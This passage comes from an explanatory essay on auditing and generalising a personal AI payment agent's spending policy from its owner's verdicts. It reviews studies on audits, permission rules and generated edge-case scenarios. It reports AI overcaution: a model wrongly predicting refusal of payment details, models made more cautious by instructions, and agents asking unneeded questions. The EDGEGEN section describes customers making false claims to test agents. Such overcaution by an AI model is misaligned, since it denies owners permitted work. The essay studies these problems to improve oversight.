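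This gives the loop a stopping rule. The system keeps asking about boundary cases until it has a draft it would act on, then audits the draft on a random sample. The system stops asking if the draft passes; otherwise, it feeds the disagreements back into the loop and audits the next draft on a new random sample.

Repeated audits need a stricter standard, because each one gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck. A policy that is wrong 5 percent of the time has about a 39 percent chance of passing at least one of ten 59-case audits. If the owner may run up to ten audits, using 104 cases in each keeps that chance within 5 percent.

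A good policy can also fail an audit. A policy with an error rate of 1 percent has only a 55 percent chance of matching 59 verdicts in a row. If 3 percent of the owner's answers are mistakes, even a perfect policy will pass only about one audit in six. The system could ask the owner again about the cases where they disagreed with the policy, but it should also repeat some cases where they agreed, because the owner's mistake can match the policy's error.

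Most of the fifty-nine questions would concern routine payments that take a few seconds to judge. At two a day, the audit would last a month.

### What the audit misses

The log has to include payments the agent declined or asked about, as well as those it made. Otherwise the audit would catch overspending but not a subscription the agent wrongly let lapse.

Even a complete log covers only past cases, so the audit's result no longer holds if the owner starts travelling for work, gives the agent a new account to manage, or updates the model that runs it. Any of these changes should trigger a new audit. A few random checks each month would also help, because the owner may not notice a gradual change.

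The owner's standards can also change, sometimes because of what the agent does. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey about data sharing that included some requests for data the task didn't need. Seventeen percent of people never chose "always share" when all the requested data was necessary, compared with 26 percent when an unnecessary item appeared. An owner who has just caught the agent in a mistake may want a stricter policy than the one that passed the audit.

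The most serious gap is that an audit can miss rare but costly errors. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is a fraudulent invoice for $5,000, and the policy pays it. An audit of 299 cases has only a 26 percent chance of including such an invoice. The policy could pass the audit with a true error rate below 1 percent and still lose more money than its correct decisions saved.

Financial auditors make large transactions more likely to be reviewed by giving every dollar an equal chance of selection, so a $5,000 invoice is a thousand times as likely to appear as a $5 fee. The owner could sample cases the same way. For the most expensive mistakes, a fixed limit is safer than any sample, because a rule like "Always ask me above $200" protects the owner whether or not the policy recognizes fraud.

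### New cases of a familiar kind

The best test of how well real people's verdicts carry over to unseen cases comes from the same study by Wu and colleagues. They asked 203 people in the United States to help train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about which data the assistant could pass to its tools, such as whether a tax program could have their Social Security number. The questions covered eight areas, including travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, people could choose always share, share once, refuse once or never share.

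To predict the answers, the researchers gave o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, each person's background, survey answers and earlier decisions. They also gave it confident predictions from a second model, which had learned from people with similar histories. They tested the system on questions it had not seen.

| Earlier questions the system saw from this person | Accuracy | "Never share" answers it wrongly predicted as "always" |
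|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

A few answers clearly helped. But "always" made up 69.3 percent of the test answers, so predicting "always" every time would have been more accurate than the system was with no history. With answers to one to four questions, the system scored about eight points above that baseline. Each question could cover several pieces of data, so the system saw more verdicts than the question counts in the table.

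The test also counted only "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of people's choices. The rest were one-off decisions by people who wanted the assistant to ask again, and these were probably the hardest to predict. An owner's boundary cases are likely to be of this kind, so 85 percent may be too high for them.

The system's accuracy varied widely between participants. It was right more than 90 percent of the time for about a third of them, but averaged 70 percent for the fifth it predicted worst. The confident predictions it borrowed from similar people were right 99.5 percent of the time for the fifth it predicted best and 89.5 percent for the fifth it predicted worst. The system usually followed these predictions even when they were wrong. This again suggests that a system that learns from other people works best for typical people.

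Payment details were among the hardest items to predict, at 59 percent accuracy. When people were willing to share them, the system predicted they would refuse 87.5 percent of the time. This errs on the side of caution, but an agent that won't use a payment card is of little use for booking trains.

A system can be more accurate if it predicts only when it is confident. With a strict confidence threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but the system made predictions for only about a quarter of the decisions. An owner who wanted that accuracy would still have to make the rest of the decisions.

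GATE's gains on held-out articles and email addresses were also on cases of a kind the person had already discussed. Both studies show that a short conversation can improve such predictions, but neither comes close to showing an error rate below 5 percent for the average person.

### Which verdicts become examples

An agent's instructions may not have room for every past verdict, so the system has to choose some as examples. The choice can make a surprising difference, even if every example is correct.

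Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four language models whether a fixed check could settle each condition in a set of rules or whether the condition needed judgment. A program can check that a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and US financial guidance, the models often disagreed.

Rhodes then gave the models more detailed instructions, including eight worked examples. Disagreement fell sharply, but on the 71 conditions where the models newly agreed, their shared answer was right only 57.7 percent of the time. When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight others that were just as correct and kept the rest of the instructions the same, the models' answers on the newly agreed conditions were right 75.9 percent of the time.

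The two sets of examples didn't settle the same conditions, so part of the gap may come from one group of conditions being easier. The figures also cover only previously disputed conditions, and the models' overall accuracy was higher. A language model supplied the reference answers, so "right" means agreement with that model's interpretation of the rules. The four models are also old.

Even so, nearly all the errors went the same way. With the first set of examples, 29 of the 30 errors were conditions labeled as needing judgment when a fixed check would have been enough. Always answering "a fixed check will do" would have been right for 74.6 percent of those 71 conditions. The models agreed because the detailed instructions had made them more cautious, and an owner could easily mistake that agreement for evidence of a clear policy.

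The system can check for this problem before the agent spends any money. It could draw several different sets of eight from the owner's verdicts, run the agent on the same recent payments with each set, and compare the decisions. If the agent pays a $12 baggage charge with one set and refuses it with another, the decision depends on which examples the agent was given, and the system should ask the owner.

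### New kinds of case

An owner's verdicts on booking fees may be a poor guide to their verdicts on refunds or charitable donations. Wu and colleagues did not test this directly, because they held out individual questions rather than whole areas. But one participant was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the smart home and tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social life, and the system predicted this person's choices correctly 49 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues suspect that it applied a pattern from one group of areas to the other.

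A researcher could use their data for a better test by training the system on seven areas and predicting a person's answers in the eighth. This would resemble the owner's situation when the agent first encounters a refund.

*EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated edge cases prepare an agent for different tasks, using an airline's customer service policy. The system extracts rules from the policy, picks the five most important, and combines them into scenarios in which a customer asks for something the rules forbid. It then finds matching records in a database. In one scenario, a customer wants to cancel a flight and claims that it has already left. The records show that it hasn't, so the agent must check before doing anything.

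The researchers used ten such scenarios to improve an agent's *harness*, which includes its instructions and the descriptions of its tools. They improved a second harness with ten scenarios written by people, then tested both harnesses on ten more human-written scenarios. The scores show the average share of each task's requirements that the agent met.

| Scenarios used to improve the harness | Gemma 4 e4b, a small Google model | GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model |
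|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Ten written by people | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Ten generated edge cases | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Ten generated cases were therefore about as useful as ten human-written ones, and which set did better depended on the model. The test used only ten scenarios, so neither difference is reliable. The researchers also used generated scenarios to pick the best version of each harness, which may have favored the one built from generated cases.

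Edge cases may carry over to unseen requests because they lead to more general instructions. With the human-written scenarios, which mostly contained requests the agent should grant, the small model's instructions grew into a 36-line checklist. With the edge cases, they became four short steps for looking up the facts, checking the policy and confirming before acting, which also apply to requests that appeared in neither set.

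More cases did not reliably help. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, the original harness scored 0.511 on 21 human-written test scenarios, while harnesses revised using 10, 30 and 60 generated scenarios scored 0.513, 0.460 and 0.463. Scores on the generated scenarios used to choose among versions kept rising over the same range, so an owner who saw only those scores would have thought the agent was improving.

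The difficulty of the cases also mattered. Training a small model directly on generated tasks raised its average best score from 0.35 to 0.67 when each task challenged one rule, but lowered it to 0.24 when each task challenged two. A slightly larger model showed much smaller differences, so the evidence is thin, but it supports starting with cases that test one rule at a time.

All these results concern a policy the airline had already written down, so the agent only had to learn to apply known rules to new requests. An owner's agent also has to work out what the rules are, and EDGEGEN provides no evidence that ten edge cases are enough for that. EDGEGEN sometimes misread even the written policy. One rule it extracted banned bags beyond the free allowance, although the airline let customers buy more for $50 each.

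### From one approval to a standing rule

Predictions go furthest beyond the reviewed cases when they turn a single verdict into a rule. Suppose the owner approves a $3 fee on a rail company's site. The system could read this as permission for that fee only, for required fees of up to $5 on that site, or for required fees of up to $5 anywhere. One verdict isn't enough to determine which of these the owner would accept.

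ConLeash, a permission system described by Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, lets the user choose. When an agent wants to search a folder of sales documents, for example, the user can permit that search alone or all searches in the folder. ConLeash describes each permission by four features: where the data come from (l₁), where they go (l₂), whether they are sensitive (t), and what the action does (E), such as read, write or delete. A new action goes ahead without a question only if it stays within an approved permission on every feature:

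l₁ ⊑ l₁′ and l₂ ⊑ l₂′ and t ⊑ t′ and E ⊑ E′

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than", and the marks show the approved permission. An agent with permission to read files in the sales folder can read another file there, but it must ask before it deletes that file or searches the user's home folder.

The researchers tested ConLeash on 984 mostly artificial sequences of actions. It made the right decision on 98.2 percent of 3,538 steps and caught every step that went beyond an earlier permission. In a separate study with 16 people, participants gave standing permission in 46 percent of their decisions, compared with 13 percent when the only standing option covered everything a tool could do. People seem more willing to commit to a rule when they can keep it narrow. In the permission-rule experiment described earlier, participants could choose only broad categories, and most chose "ask".

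ConLeash was weak on rules that depend on distinctions it doesn't record. It couldn't properly enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events", because its four features don't distinguish colleagues' addresses from outsiders'. It also can't express "allow this for today". Participants in the study also wrote 48 prohibitions of their own. ConLeash enforced 45, but the other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague to enforce.

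The language model that translates each action into the four features also caused trouble. It sometimes described a later use of a tool as broader than the approved one when nothing important had changed, so ConLeash asked an unnecessary question.

These tests show that ConLeash usually applies a rule as written, but not whether the rule was too broad or too narrow, because the correct answers came from the approved boundary and not from a person's judgment of each later action. If the owner approved required fees of up to $5 anywhere and then objected to a $4 fee from a ticket reseller, these tests would still count paying it as correct.

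Janus, a system for experimenting with agents' permissions, also has an assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule. Yan reports that in Janus's evaluation with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one. A preview of a proposed rule should therefore include cases near the limit of what it covers, such as a $5 fee on a site the owner has never used.

### Longer chains of action

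Even if a system judges single actions well, its errors add up over a long task. In sequences that used tools from only one source, ConLeash was right on 98.7 percent of steps and got every step right in 96.1 percent of sequences. In sequences that combined several sources, those figures were 95.7 percent and 82.6 percent. If errors were independent, a system that was right on 95.7 percent of steps would complete a 20-step task without an error only 42 percent of the time.

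Many of ConLeash's errors were unnecessary questions, which annoy people but do little damage. A series of actions is more dangerous when the owner would accept each one but reject the overall result, as with the twenty $4 fees in one afternoon. An agent could also book a cheap flight, then a required airport transfer, then a hotel because the flight lands at midnight, and spend more than a direct flight would have cost.

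ConLeash handles one version of this problem by tracking sensitive data from step to step. If an agent reads a private file, compresses it and tries to email the result, ConLeash still treats the data as sensitive and can block the email. A payments agent could keep a running total in the same way. But someone has to know in advance what to track, and a total wouldn't show that the cheap flight was a bad choice.

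None of these experiments used a person's verdicts on single steps to predict their verdict on a whole chain of actions. In Wu and colleagues' study, people judged separate requests for data. Yan's participants supervised an entire simulated day but approved or refused one action at a time. EDGEGEN's tasks ran over several steps, but the researchers scored them against requirements derived from a company's rules.

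The owner can still audit chains by treating each trip as one case and judging everything the agent did for it. If the owner approves 59 randomly chosen trips in a row, that is evidence that the agent makes mistakes on fewer than 5 percent of trips. But an owner who takes 20 trips a year would need about three years to collect that many, and would probably have replaced the agent by then.
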